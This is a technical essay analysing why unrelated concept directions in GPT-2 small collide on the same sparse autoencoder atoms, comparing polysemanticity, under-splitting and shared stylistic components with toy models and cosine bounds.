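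Mencattini and colleagues are even more critical of the usual scores. According to their theory, SAEs with tighter limits on rate and distortion should be more polysemantic. They compared pairs of Gemma SAEs in which one had no higher rate or distortion than the other, and at least one of the two was lower. The standard score for automatic labels ranked 89 per cent of these pairs in the wrong order, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This test may underrate the score, because the theory describes the best possible SAE under each limit and real SAEs may fall short of it. Still, a good score for atom 14149 would be weak evidence that it has only one meaning.

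Whether an atom has several meanings also depends on what counts as one meaning. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs. An atom in a ReLU SAE fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary, which is a single set. That set can include all texts on astronomy and all texts on law, but it cannot be identical to both. By this definition, the atom always has exactly one concept, and it is polysemantic only relative to the concepts that people have names for. Atom 14149 might respond to something like specialised expository writing, and Bal's eight subjects would then be examples of its one meaning.

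The same paper shows how polysemantic atoms could still be useful in combination. If two atoms each fire on several subjects but have only one in common, the two firing together identify that subject. A dictionary of 24,576 atoms has about 302 million pairs. If Bal's dictionary works this way, which nobody has shown, astronomy and law could share an atom and still be distinguishable.

### What cosines a mixed atom would have

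Let $v_1, \dots, v_n$ be concept directions of length one, all at right angles, and suppose the atom is their mean, rescaled to length one. Its cosine with each of them is

$$\frac{v_i \cdot (v_1 + \dots + v_n)}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If an atom represents several unrelated concepts equally, its cosine with each is 0.35 for eight concepts, 0.45 for five and 0.50 for four, the numbers of concepts that matched Bal's four atoms. So weak matches are not evidence against polysemanticity. An atom that represents eight concepts could easily be the nearest atom for all of them if none has an atom of its own, because the best of 24,576 random cosines is only about 0.15. A cosine of 0.5 is not evidence against polysemanticity either, because an equal mixture of four concepts would just reach Bal's threshold for all of them.

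Real mixtures need not be equal, and real concept directions need not be at right angles. The general limit comes from the Gram matrix, which is the table of the directions' cosines with each other. If $V$ is the matrix whose columns are the concept directions, the Gram matrix is $V^\top V$, and any atom $d$ of length one satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos^2(v_i, d) = d^\top V V^\top d \le \lambda_{\max}(V^\top V),$$

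where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. For directions at right angles, this eigenvalue is 1. It grows as they overlap, and reversing some of the directions doesn't change it, so the limit applies equally to positive and negative matches.

For atom 14149, Bal reports cosines between 0.30 and 0.70 in absolute value. One of the eight must be 0.70 and the others at least 0.30, so their squares add up to at least $0.49 + 7 \times 0.09 = 1.12$. The eight concept directions cannot all be at right angles, because the sum would then be at most 1. But they need to overlap only slightly to reach 1.12. For eight random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest possible sum is the largest eigenvalue of their matrix of cosines, which is roughly $(1 + \sqrt{8/768})^2$, or about 1.2.

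The range also allows a sum as high as $7 \times 0.49 + 0.09 = 3.52$. If all pairs of directions had the same cosine $r$, the largest eigenvalue would be $1 + 7r$, and a sum of 3.52 would need an $r$ of at least 0.36. So we can't tell from the range alone whether the eight directions are nearly unrelated or overlap heavily.

The full list of cosines would show which is closer to the truth. A sum well above 1.2 would mean the concept directions overlap much more than random ones. A polysemantic atom could not cause that overlap, because Bal computed the directions from GPT-2's activations without using the SAE.

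Even the lowest possible sum, 1.12, is hard to reconcile with this view. If the eight directions overlap no more than random ones, that sum requires about 93 per cent (1.12 divided by 1.2) of the atom's squared length to lie in the space they span. The atom would then consist almost entirely of these eight concepts, with little room for subjects Bal did not test, which would be a strange coincidence given how many other subjects GPT-2 represents. It seems more likely that the concept directions overlap more than random ones, although the atom could still have several meanings if they do.

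### The problem of negative matches

The main objection to this view is that some of the eight cosines are negative. An atom whose cosine with a concept is negative moves the reconstruction away from that concept, so it cannot represent it. In these cases, the prompts with the concept also lie lower along the atom's direction than the prompts without it, so the atom may be responding to something in the contrast prompts.

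Hedging gives a partial answer, because it predicts atoms with both positive and negative components. But a negative component corrects for a concept that tends to be absent when the atom fires, so it is not another meaning of the atom. For rare topics, its magnitude should also be much smaller than 0.30. An antipodal pair would explain a large negative cosine more naturally.

A better reply is that polysemanticity doesn't have to explain every match. If five of the eight cosines are positive, the atom could still have five unrelated meanings, and the three negative matches could be a side effect of the unsigned search. How well this reply works depends on the signs, which Bal doesn't report for each concept. If only one cosine is positive, at most one of the eight concepts is a meaning of the atom. If the cosines for astronomy, cryptography and law are all positive, the case for a polysemantic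 atom is much stronger, but the atom would still have to fire on those prompts.

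## Second view: the dictionary has too few directions for the concepts

In his abstract, Bal favours under-splitting, the explanation that the dictionary has too few separate directions. On this view, atom 14149 is the closest match the dictionary has for astronomy, cryptography and law, but need not represent any of them. Bal takes the idea from the collisions in his toy model.

### Thirty-two features in eight dimensions

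The toy model compresses an input $x$ of 32 numbers, one per feature, into eight numbers, $h = Wx$, and then approximates the input as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. Column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Each feature is absent from 95 per cent of inputs and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The loss gives feature $i$ a weight of $0.9^i$, so earlier features matter more. The trained model represents the 22 most important features and drops the other ten.

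Eight dimensions can hold at most eight directions at right angles, so the model stored some of its 22 features as antipodal pairs. Suppose features 1 and 8 have exactly opposite directions of length one. Their shared axis then holds $x_1 - x_8$, and the ReLU recovers whichever feature is present. The model loses information only if both are present, when strengths of 0.8 and 0.3 come out as 0.5 and 0. Both are present on only 0.25 per cent of inputs ($0.05^2$), so the pairing saves a dimension and rarely loses information.

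Bal trained SAEs with 128 atoms on the vectors $h$ and examined two of them closely. One keeps four atoms active and recovered all 22 features. The other keeps 13 active and recovered 18, and he deliberately included it as a poor example.

### Specificity

To test whether a matched atom affects its feature and little else, Bal uses a ratio that he calls specificity. For ablation, he takes inputs that contain only feature $i$, sets the matched atom's activation to zero and measures the change in the toy model's outputs:

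$$\text{ablation specificity} = \frac{\text{drop in output } i}{\text{mean absolute change in the other outputs}}.$$

Steering specificity measures the effect of turning an atom on instead of ablating it. Bal takes inputs without the feature, forces the atom on with the sign of its match, and divides the rise in output $i$ by the mean change in the other outputs. A value of 1 means the intervention changed output $i$ only as much as it changed the other outputs on average. An ablation specificity of zero can mean that the effect was weak or that the atom was already inactive, so Bal reports the fired fraction next to it.

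In the better SAE, the median was 134 for ablation and 38 for steering. For the seven GPT-2 concepts that reached the cosine threshold, the medians were 1.63 and 2.23. The GPT-2 outputs are the model's scores for words associated with each concept, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but even the best GPT-2 matches had far less selective effects than the toy matches.

### Five collisions in the toy model

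Features 1 and 8 point in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.9998), and both matched atom 78 in the better SAE. The atom fired on every input containing feature 1, with an ablation specificity of 535. It never fired for feature 8, although its unsigned cosine with that feature was 0.9997. But when Bal set the atom's activation to a negative value, feature 8's output rose with a specificity of 310.

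He found five such cases across the two SAEs:

| Active atoms | Shared atom | Features | Cosine with the silent feature | Steering specificity for the silent feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78 | 1 and 8 | 0.9997 | 310 |
| 4 | 22 | 0 and 5 | 0.9998 | 203 |
| 13 | 22 | 0 and 5 | 0.986 to 0.9995 | 143 to 261 |
| 13 | 21 | 1 and 8 | 0.986 to 0.9995 | 143 to 261 |
| 13 | 39 | 4 and 2 | 0.986 to 0.9995 | 143 to 261 |

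Bal gives the values for the last three rows only as a group. Both SAEs learned from the same toy model, so the five cases involve only three different pairs of features. He also trained the toy model with only one random seed.

The high steering specificity is not very surprising, because forcing atom 78 to a negative value adds a vector that points almost exactly along feature 8, which should raise feature 8's output. The SAE could not make atom 78 negative on its own, because its encoder never produces negative activations.

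### The unsigned search would produce these collisions anyway

Bal's matches don't establish his conclusion that the SAE learned one atom for each shared axis. If two features have exactly opposite directions, every atom in the dictionary has the same unsigned cosine with both, so the search must return the same atom for both. This would happen even if the dictionary had a second atom pointing the other way.

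Features 1 and 8 are about 1.1 degrees short of opposite, so the search could in principle separate them. But an atom with a cosine of 0.999 with feature 8 would rank below atom 78, which has 0.9997. Such an atom might well fire whenever feature 8 is present, and Bal's search would miss it. Alternatively, several other atoms might reconstruct feature 8 together. A signed search of the same dictionary should show whether it has a separate atom for feature 8.

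There is some reason to expect one. Features 4 and 2 are also nearly opposite, but both of their matched atoms fired in the better SAE, so it probably had an atom for each end of their axis. It had 128 atoms for 22 features, which is more than enough to do this.

A theoretical result supports the same conclusion. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives the best dictionary for data on a single line, under the standard loss with a penalty on total activation. If more than half of the data sit at one extreme, one atom is enough, because the decoder's offset can sit there too. Otherwise, the best dictionary has two atoms pointing in opposite directions. Along the axis of an antipodal pair, about 90 per cent of the toy inputs are at zero, with roughly 5 per cent on each side. Zero lies between the extremes, so under this rule the best dictionary has two atoms. Bal's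 TopK SAEs use a different loss and eight-dimensional data, so this result is a reason for doubt rather than a refutation.

Real SAEs do learn two atoms for one line. Sun and colleagues gave each atom a score that is close to 1 if another atom has nearly opposite weights in both the encoder and the decoder. Most atoms that fired on over 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9, and frequently firing atoms showed the same trend in an SAE for GPT-2. According to Dorrell's account of the same work, the pairs did not form in SAEs that allow negative activations. So an SAE seems to use a pair of atoms to represent a line that has data on both sides.

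The toy collisions are therefore good evidence that the model stores features in antipodal pairs, but weak evidence that the dictionary has too few directions.

### From two features to eight concepts

An axis has only two ends, so an antipodal pair can explain why two concepts match one atom, but not why eight do. This explanation also predicts absolute cosines close to 1, while those for atom 14149 range from 0.30 to 0.70. Opposite signs alone don't show that two concepts are antipodal, because concepts with cosines of 0.30 and −0.30 with an atom can be anywhere from 35 to 180 degrees apart.

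Bal could reply that the GPT-2 directions are rough estimates and that errors lower the cosines. This is possible, but the errors would have to be very large. If a feature lies exactly on the atom's axis and the error is at right angles to it, a cosine of 0.30 requires an error 3.2 times as long as the feature. Even then, this would explain only two of the eight concepts, unless several of them are really one feature.

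Another arrangement that Bal found may be a better parallel. In a toy model with 160 features in 20 dimensions, where each feature was absent from 99 per cent of inputs, every feature overlapped slightly with very many others, and none had its own dimension or a single partner. Bal didn't train an SAE on this model, so nobody knows whether such crowding produces collisions of eight features.

Work on frequently firing atoms suggests another way one axis could match many subjects with both signs. Sun and colleagues found antipodal pairs of atoms in Gemma 2 2B that seem to track whatever a text is about. In one text, the two atoms of a pair tracked facts about casinos and the search for a buyer. In another, they tracked healthcare and a press conference. When the researchers steered with this pair, a language model tried to judge which atom they had used by comparing the output with examples.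 It could usually tell when the examples came from the same text, calling only 4 per cent of cases unclear, but it called 71 per cent unclear when they came from other texts.

Atom 14149 might belong to such a pair. Its sign for astronomy would then depend on the prompts, not on astronomy. But these pairs come from the middle layers of a different model, and Sun and colleagues accept that the atoms may instead represent a general property that is hard to describe. Even if atom 14149 does belong to such a pair, it would match many concepts because its direction is used for many subjects, not because the dictionary has too few directions.

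### Rare subjects may have no atom

The dictionary has 24,576 atoms, or about 296 for each of Bal's 83 concepts, and GPT-2's 768 dimensions could hold 83 directions at right angles. But those concepts share the space with everything else in the training text, and training doesn't reserve atoms for the subjects an auditor later chooses.

If a feature appears on a share $p$ of tokens with strength $s$, giving it an atom removes about $p s^2$ of squared error per token. An atom for a common formatting pattern can therefore reduce error more than an atom for an academic subject. If training first learns the atoms that reduce error most, even a large dictionary may have no atom for beekeeping or cryptography.

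The best evidence for this comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which trained eight SAEs of different sizes on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. One has as many atoms as Bal's.

| Atoms | Average active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
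| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The first doubling reduces the error by 18 per cent and the last by only 6 per cent. Increasing the dictionary from 24,576 to 98,304 atoms reduces the error by 14 per cent, so a dictionary of Bal's size leaves out something that a larger one captures.

The paper uses a method called stitching to find out what the larger dictionaries add. It inserts an atom from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the error again. If the error falls, the atom carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and the paper calls it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the new atom duplicates it. Testing every combination would take too long, so the paper classifies an atom as novel if its cosine similarity with every atom in the smaller SAE is below 0.7.

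By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 atoms in the larger SAE are novel. Adding them to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10 per cent, a little over half the improvement from doubling the dictionary. One of them is the "make sure" atom. On tokens where it fires, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The paper also cites Templeton's 2024 finding that a large SAE had atoms for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

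So dictionaries do leave out some quite specific concepts, but it is harder to believe that they leave out law. In the SAE with 24,576 atoms, the average atom fires on about one token in 570 (42.9 out of 24,576). Legal text probably makes up a larger share of the web text used for training, although nobody has counted. The argument is more convincing for beekeeping and glassblowing, but Bal doesn't say whether those were among the colliding concepts.

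### A missing concept should switch on its nearest atom

If a concept has no atom of its own, the SAE can still reduce its error by using a nearby atom as a substitute. Suppose the concept adds $a v_c$ to the activation vector, where $v_c$ has length one, and no other atom reconstructs any of it. Raising the activation of a silent atom $d_j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ reduces the squared error by about $2\varepsilon a \cos(v_c, d_j)$ and adds $\lambda\varepsilon$ to the penalty. Firing the atom pays if

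$$a\cos(v_c, d_j) > \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

At a cosine of 0.30, this means any strength above about $1.7\lambda$. Dorrell derives a more general version of this condition for when the best dictionary can leave out a concept.

For concepts with positive cosines, the second view is largely the same as the first, because a shortage of atoms would make the nearest one polysemantic. The views differ only if that atom does not activate. This could happen if the concept is weak, if other atoms already account for its component along $d_j$, or if the encoder, which has only one layer, fails to find the best activations.

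None of this applies to a concept with a negative cosine, because firing the atom would only add to the error.

### More atoms do not simply mean more concepts

Enlarging the dictionary may not be enough to fix under-splitting, because many of the extra atoms go to finer versions of concepts that the dictionary already has. This is called feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues found that an atom for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII characters.

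Other new atoms stand for combinations. Three colours and three shapes need six atoms if the SAE represents a blue square as blue plus square. With nine atoms, it can have one for each coloured shape and use one atom per input instead of two, which lowers the penalty. Two perpendicular atoms with activations of 1 incur a penalty of $2\lambda$, while a single atom halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$.

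To see how common it is for atoms to combine simpler concepts, "Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the atoms of a 49,152-atom GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 directions, used about four of them for each atom, and explained 55 per cent of the variance in the atoms. It broke an atom for Albert Einstein into parts that include science, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an atom's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right atom from five options in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the atoms of small SAEs trained directly on GPT-2.

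Splitting has no natural stopping point as the dictionary grows. Dorrell shows that, with enough atoms, the best dictionary has one atom for every ray of data leading out from the decoder's offset. So there may be no dictionary size at which each concept has exactly one atom.

Larger dictionaries don't reliably give a better single atom for a given concept, either. In the stitching paper, the accuracy with which one atom could predict known properties, such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review, didn't rise steadily with dictionary size, and the pattern differed between datasets. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) reports a related gap in Gemma-2-2B. When the dictionary grew 64-fold, from 16,384 atoms to 1,048,576, the paper's measure of representational capacity grew 15.6 times, but its measure of causal capacity, which concerns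 influence on the model's output, grew only 4.35 times.

Too much splitting could even cause collisions. If a dictionary splits law into 16 atoms at right angles, an equal mixture of them has a cosine of only 0.25 with each, so an unrelated atom with a cosine of 0.30 would be the best match. In practice, atoms that split from the same parent usually resemble each other. If any two of the 16 had a cosine of 0.5, the mixture would have a cosine of 0.73 with each, well above the unrelated atom's 0.30. Splitting therefore explains a collision only if the law atoms have little similarity to each other.

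### Atoms that fall silent on their own concept

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes feature absorption, which is related to splitting but less obvious. An atom seems to represent a general concept but does not activate on some examples of it, because a more specific atom represents the concept there instead.

In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, atom 6510 fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Atom 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", fires instead. Its cosine with the "starts with S" direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of atom 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Ablating atom 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Removing the "starts with S" part from the atom before repeating the ablation eliminated the effect.

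They reproduced this in a toy model with four perpendicular features and four atoms. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned each one perfectly. When feature 1 could occur only with feature 0, the atom for feature 0 stopped firing on inputs that had both, and the atom for feature 1 became a mixture of the two. A shortage of atoms didn't cause this, because the SAE had one for every feature. The mixture lets one atom fire instead of two, as with the blue square.

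Absorption was more frequent in larger and sparser SAEs. But in later toy experiments, Chanin and colleagues found that hedging disappeared once the SAE had as many atoms as there were features. So making a dictionary larger can remove hedging while increasing absorption.

Dorrell shows that such gaps follow from the loss. If one concept occurs only when another does, the best dictionary can't give each concept its own atom that fires whenever the concept is present. He tested this on an SAE that Bloom had trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, apparently the one Bal audited. Among 3,700 frequently active atoms, no pair broke the rule on the kind of web text used for training, but some pairs did on other kinds of data. For example, one atom that responds to islands and beaches in web text also fired inside nested indentation in code. Bal's English prompts are much closer to the training text,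 and no pair broke the rule on English Wikipedia.

Absorption can explain why an atom doesn't activate on a concept it seems to match, without requiring an antipodal pair. It doesn't explain why unrelated concepts share an atom, because it requires a general concept that is present whenever a specific one is. But it suggests a more plausible form of under-splitting. Astronomy, cryptography and law might all fall under a broader concept, such as technical or scholarly writing. If the dictionary has an atom for the broad concept but none for the three subjects, that atom could be the closest match for all of them. A dictionary that had split further would have a separate atom for each subject, combining it with the broad concept, and those atoms would be closer matches.

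This version doesn't require packing into opposite directions, and it fits cosines of 0.30 to 0.70 well, because a subject would share only part of its direction with the broad concept. If it is right, atom 14149 should fire on prompts about all the subjects it stands in for, and its cosines with them should be positive. Bal's negative matches would still need another explanation.

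## Third view: the concept directions share something other than the concept

The atom and the dictionary may both be sound. On this view, atom 14149 has one meaning, such as a style of writing, and it matches astronomy, cryptography and law because Bal's directions for those subjects all contain some of that style. Bal leaves this possibility open, and his templated country prompts collided more often, which suggests that wording can have such an effect. This explanation requires that something other than the concept remains after he subtracts one group of prompts from the other, and that a fairly small amount of it is enough to determine which atom is nearest.

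### What survives the subtraction

Subtracting one activation vector from another cancels anything that all activation vectors have in common. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) built a direction for corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts for Gemma 2 2B. On ordinary text, this model's activation vectors have a large negative component along atom 4888, whatever the text is about, and the SAE's encoder has an offset of 86.20 to compensate. Both prompts in a pair have this component, so the corrigibility direction lacks it.

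Feeding a concept direction into the encoder is therefore a risky way to check a match. The offset then has nothing to cancel, so atom 4888 fires strongly on the corrigibility direction (95.04) and almost as strongly on a vector of zeros (89.06). Four of the five most active atoms were the same for both vectors. Other short directions would presumably activate mostly the same atoms, so unrelated concepts would seem to share them. Bal avoids this problem by comparing concept directions only with decoder vectors.

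A shared component must therefore be something that differs between the concept prompts and the contrast prompts. Astronomy, cryptography and law are specialised subjects, so if the contrast prompts are about everyday life, each direction will include the difference between everyday and specialised writing. The concept prompts may also be longer or more formal. If several concepts had the same eight contrast prompts, the quirks of those prompts would affect all of their directions. Bal writes that each concept "supplies" eight prompts of each kind, which suggests that the sets are separate but doesn't confirm it.

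Final punctuation matters here because Bal takes the activation vector at the last token. If every prompt ends in a full stop, the last token is the same in both groups, and the difference between their activations comes from what GPT-2 stores there about the sentence and what may follow it. If only the concept prompts end in full stops, all 83 directions include the difference between a full stop and other tokens.

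Some of that difference could remain by chance. If each prompt had a 50% chance of ending in a full stop, the share that did would typically differ by about 25 percentage points between two groups of eight prompts, and would be equal for only one concept in five. Bal doesn't say how his prompts end.

Sampling noise is the other impurity. Let $s^2$ be the average squared distance between a single prompt's activation vector and the mean for prompts of its kind. The error in a difference between two averages of eight then has an expected squared length of

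$$\frac{s^2}{8} + \frac{s^2}{8} = \frac{s^2}{4}.$$

If individual prompts typically lie twice as far from their mean as the two means lie from each other, the error is about as long as the true difference, so about half of the estimated direction's squared length is noise. Bal reports neither distance, but this doesn't seem an extreme case, because sentences on one subject can differ a lot.

More prompts would reduce the noise but not a consistent difference in style. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello, 2025) proves a related result for experiments that compare the average activations of atoms in a treated and an untreated group. As the sample grows, standard tests eventually flag every atom that responds even slightly to whatever the treatment changed. In the paper's simulation, one channel carries the effect and the others respond to it only a hundredth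 as strongly, but with enough data the tests flag all of them.

Their setting is a randomised trial, so the treatment is the only systematic difference between the groups. But Bal's two groups of prompts can also differ in anything that depends on how he wrote them. Eight thousand prompts written the same way would measure any difference in style as precisely as the difference in concept.

#### Evidence from steering

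Attempts to clean concept directions provide some evidence that the directions contain irrelevant material. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses an SAE to find the atoms that best separate the two groups of examples. An atom scores highly if its average activation differs between the groups and its activation varies little within each group. The method multiplies the activations of the top-scoring atoms by 10 to 100 and rebuilds the activation vectors before computing the direction.

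Cleaning the difference-in-means directions improved steering on the open model Llama-3.1-8B for all six concepts tested. Success was measured as the rise in the share of outputs that showed the desired behaviour. It went from 20 to 36 per cent for political speech but only from 28 to 30 per cent for corrigibility. Each concept had 50 test prompts, so the smallest gain is a single prompt. The cleaned version also had extra settings to tune.

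They also amplified the atoms outside the top-scoring set, and steering usually got worse. This shows that irrelevant components can make steering worse, but it doesn't show how much of them the original directions contained, because multiplying almost any irrelevant activation by 20 or more could spoil a direction.

The method wouldn't remove a consistent difference in style. If every concept prompt ended in a full stop and no contrast prompt did, an atom for full stops would separate the groups perfectly and get one of the highest scores, so cleaning would make the problem worse.

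### How a small shared part can decide the match

Suppose each concept direction has length one and consists of a shared part and a part of its own:

$$v_c = a\,m + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;r_c.$$

Here $m$ is the shared direction and $r_c$ is specific to the concept. Both have length one and are at right angles to each other, and $a$ sets how much of $m$ the concept direction contains. The cosine with an atom $d$ is

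$$v_c \cdot d = a\,(m \cdot d) + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;(r_c \cdot d).$$

If $a = 0.5$, the shared part accounts for a quarter of the squared length. Suppose an atom has a cosine of 0.6 with $m$ and is unrelated to the concepts themselves. The second term is then zero, and the atom's cosine with every concept direction is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$. An atom that represents the concept but has no component along $m$ has a cosine of $0.866\,(r_c \cdot d)$ with that concept's direction, so it is the better match only if its cosine with $r_c$ is above $0.30/0.866$, or about 0.35.

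If the concept-specific parts are at right angles, any two concept directions have a cosine of $a^2$, which is 0.25 here. That is about seven times the typical size for random directions, but someone comparing two concepts would probably not be alarmed by it. The table gives results for other values of $a$, keeping the atom's cosine with $m$ at 0.6.

| $a$ | Cosine between two concept directions | Cosine of each with the shared atom | Cosine with $r_c$ that a rival atom needs |
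|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

The search can return the atom for style even if the dictionary represents the concept well. If nine perpendicular atoms share the law-specific part equally, each has a cosine of 0.33 with that part, just under the 0.35 needed to outscore the style atom when $a$ is 0.5.

This model fits the reported cosines for atom 14149. If the atom pointed exactly along $m$, its cosine with each concept would equal that concept's $a$, so the range of 0.30 to 0.70 would mean that the shared part makes up 9 to 49 per cent of each direction's squared length. The model also explains why the eight directions seem to overlap more than random ones, which the atom's being polysemantic cannot explain.

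Overlap of roughly this size occurs in *From Stories to Features*, where the direction for warmth has a median cosine of 0.163 with the directions for other concepts. That corresponds to an $a$ of about 0.40. An atom with a cosine of 0.6 to the shared part would then match each concept at 0.24, well above the 0.15 expected from the best of 24,576 random directions. The paper's concept directions came from 500 stories per pole, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the overlap. But the overlap may be part of what the concepts mean, since warmth is related to many other traits.

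The simple model also predicts too many matches. If all 83 directions had the same $a$ of 0.5, the shared atom would be the best match for every concept without a closer atom of its own, but atom 14149 matched only eight. Either most of the other concepts had a closer atom, or the shared part varies in strength, or there are several shared parts, each common to a few concepts. Having several shared parts would fit the four atoms that Bal names, but it would also make the explanation more flexible and so harder to refute.

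### What the public entries show for two of the atoms

Neuronpedia's entries for atoms 17413 and 17241, which together matched nine of the 22 colliding concepts, give this view some support. GPT-3.5-turbo labelled atom 17413 "descriptions of visual scenes", and GPT-4o-mini labelled it "sentences that end with a period". Beekeeping, cartography and law have little in common, but short written descriptions of them could easily share both properties.

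The two labels are less different than they look. Neuronpedia also lists the ten tokens whose scores the atom's direction raises most, including "Behind", "Others", "Dozens", "Across" and "Suddenly". Eight of the ten start with a capital letter, and most of those eight are words that would open a sentence in a story or news report. So the atom may fire at the end of a sentence in descriptive prose, when the model is about to predict how the next sentence starts.

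Neuronpedia labels atom 17241 "phrases related to space exploration and technology" and "references to scientific and technological concepts". The tokens the atom raises most include "Engineers", "Scientists", "Researchers" and "NASA". Again, many of these could open a sentence. "Scientists" appears without a leading space, the form GPT-2 typically uses at the start of a line. This atom may therefore also fire at the end of sentences, but in writing about science.

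If both guesses are right, a direction taken from the last token of a complete sentence should match atoms like these. Atom 17413 would match something the prompts have in common, whatever their subject. Atom 17241 would match a broad subject that some of the concepts may really belong to, in which case the shared part isn't an impurity.

Both atoms fire fairly often. Atom 17413 is active on 0.443 per cent of tokens and atom 17241 on 1.009 per cent, compared with an average of about 0.17 per cent in the GPT-2 dictionary of the same size from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. These rates fit broad meanings better than narrow ones. But "sentences that end with a period" is too broad a label for atom 17413, because full stops make up much more than 0.443 per cent of tokens. If they make up 4 per cent, the atom fires on at most about one in nine of them.

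A LessWrong post on GPT-2 small, *a peek inside the black box part 1*, reports a similar pattern. Atoms that specialised in one category of text detected syntactic patterns rather than subject matter, even in later layers. The exploration was hands-on rather than systematic, but it used ready-made SAEs for the same model. It shows how comparing kinds of text can pick out their form instead of their content.

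This evidence is only suggestive, because language models wrote the labels and the entries list no example texts on which the atoms fire. The tokens an atom promotes indicate its effect on the output, which may differ from what makes it fire. We also can't infer what atom 14149 means from the entries for these two atoms.

#### One label can fit many atoms

Even an accurate label may not identify a single atom. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that other researchers had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1 per cent of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. On average, knowing the label left as much uncertainty about which feature it described as a choice among about seven features.

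These figures probably overstate the problem for a single dictionary. The features come from many layers, each with its own SAE, and more than half of the reused labels appear in at least two layers. Many of the features also concern grammatical number, so they are more alike than a random sample would be. But McCann argues, without testing it, that machine-written labels should be reused at least as often as human ones, because automatic methods use fewer examples and tend to produce short, general descriptions.

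The dictionary may have many atoms with the same end-of-sentence label. If so, the label doesn't explain why so many concepts in Bal's collisions matched 17413 rather than another of these atoms. Suppose two of them have cosines of 0.60 and 0.55 with the shared direction. With $a$ at 0.5, their scores differ by only 0.025, and small random overlaps with the concept-specific parts would put the second atom ahead for about a quarter of concepts. If twenty atoms had cosines this close, the matches would be spread among them. A shared component produces a large collision only if one atom is clearly closer to it than the rest.

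### Why the matches have both signs

If all the concept prompts were more formal than their contrast prompts, an atom for formal writing would have a positive cosine with every concept, and an atom for casual writing would have a negative cosine with every concept. Bal found a mix of positive and negative cosines for atom 14149, so a style common to all the concept prompts is not enough to explain it.

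Some concepts' prompts may have more of a certain property than their contrast prompts, and others less. For example, prompts about law may be more abstract than everyday writing, while prompts about glassblowing may be more concrete. An atom for abstract writing would then match law with a positive sign and glassblowing with a negative one. These signs would stay the same if Bal wrote new prompts in the same way.

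The shared atom's meaning can also come from the contrast prompts, because anything typical of them enters the concept direction with a minus sign. In the corrigibility experiment, Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2 per cent of the atoms that fired on either kind of prompt fired more strongly on the contrast prompts, so negative components are normal in such directions. If Bal's contrast prompts for law included sentences about physics, an atom that always meant science could match law with a negative cosine and astronomy with a positive one.

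A search that ignored negative cosines might not give a better answer. Mayne and colleagues found an atom, 14004, that fired strongly on the contrast prompts but not on the corrigible ones, so the corrigibility direction has a negative component along it. Another atom, 3517, points in nearly the opposite direction to 14004 (cosine −0.82) and rarely fired on either kind of prompt. When the researchers fed the corrigibility direction into the SAE, atom 3517 fired and atom 14004 did not.

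Bal's unsigned search would probably handle this case better. If a concept direction had a cosine of −0.5 with atom 14004 and no other connection to atom 3517, its cosine with 3517 would be 0.41. An unsigned search would return 14004, the atom that responds to the contrast prompts, while a signed search would rank 3517 higher. But the fired fraction for 14004 would be about zero, because Bal measures it only on prompts with the concept. An atom that seems silent for a concept may therefore be active on the contrast prompts.

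Mayne and colleagues suggest running every prompt through the SAE and then subtracting the average activations. This keeps the encoder's inputs normal and allows negative components. It also requires two SAE reconstructions per pair, each with its own error. They leave the idea for future work.

#### Noise along a few dominant axes

Sampling noise is the simplest source of mixed signs, since it pushes each concept direction toward or away from an atom at random. Activations vary much more along some axes than others, so this noise is not spread evenly. If it were spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, its typical cosine with any one atom would be below 0.03, too small to cause large collisions.

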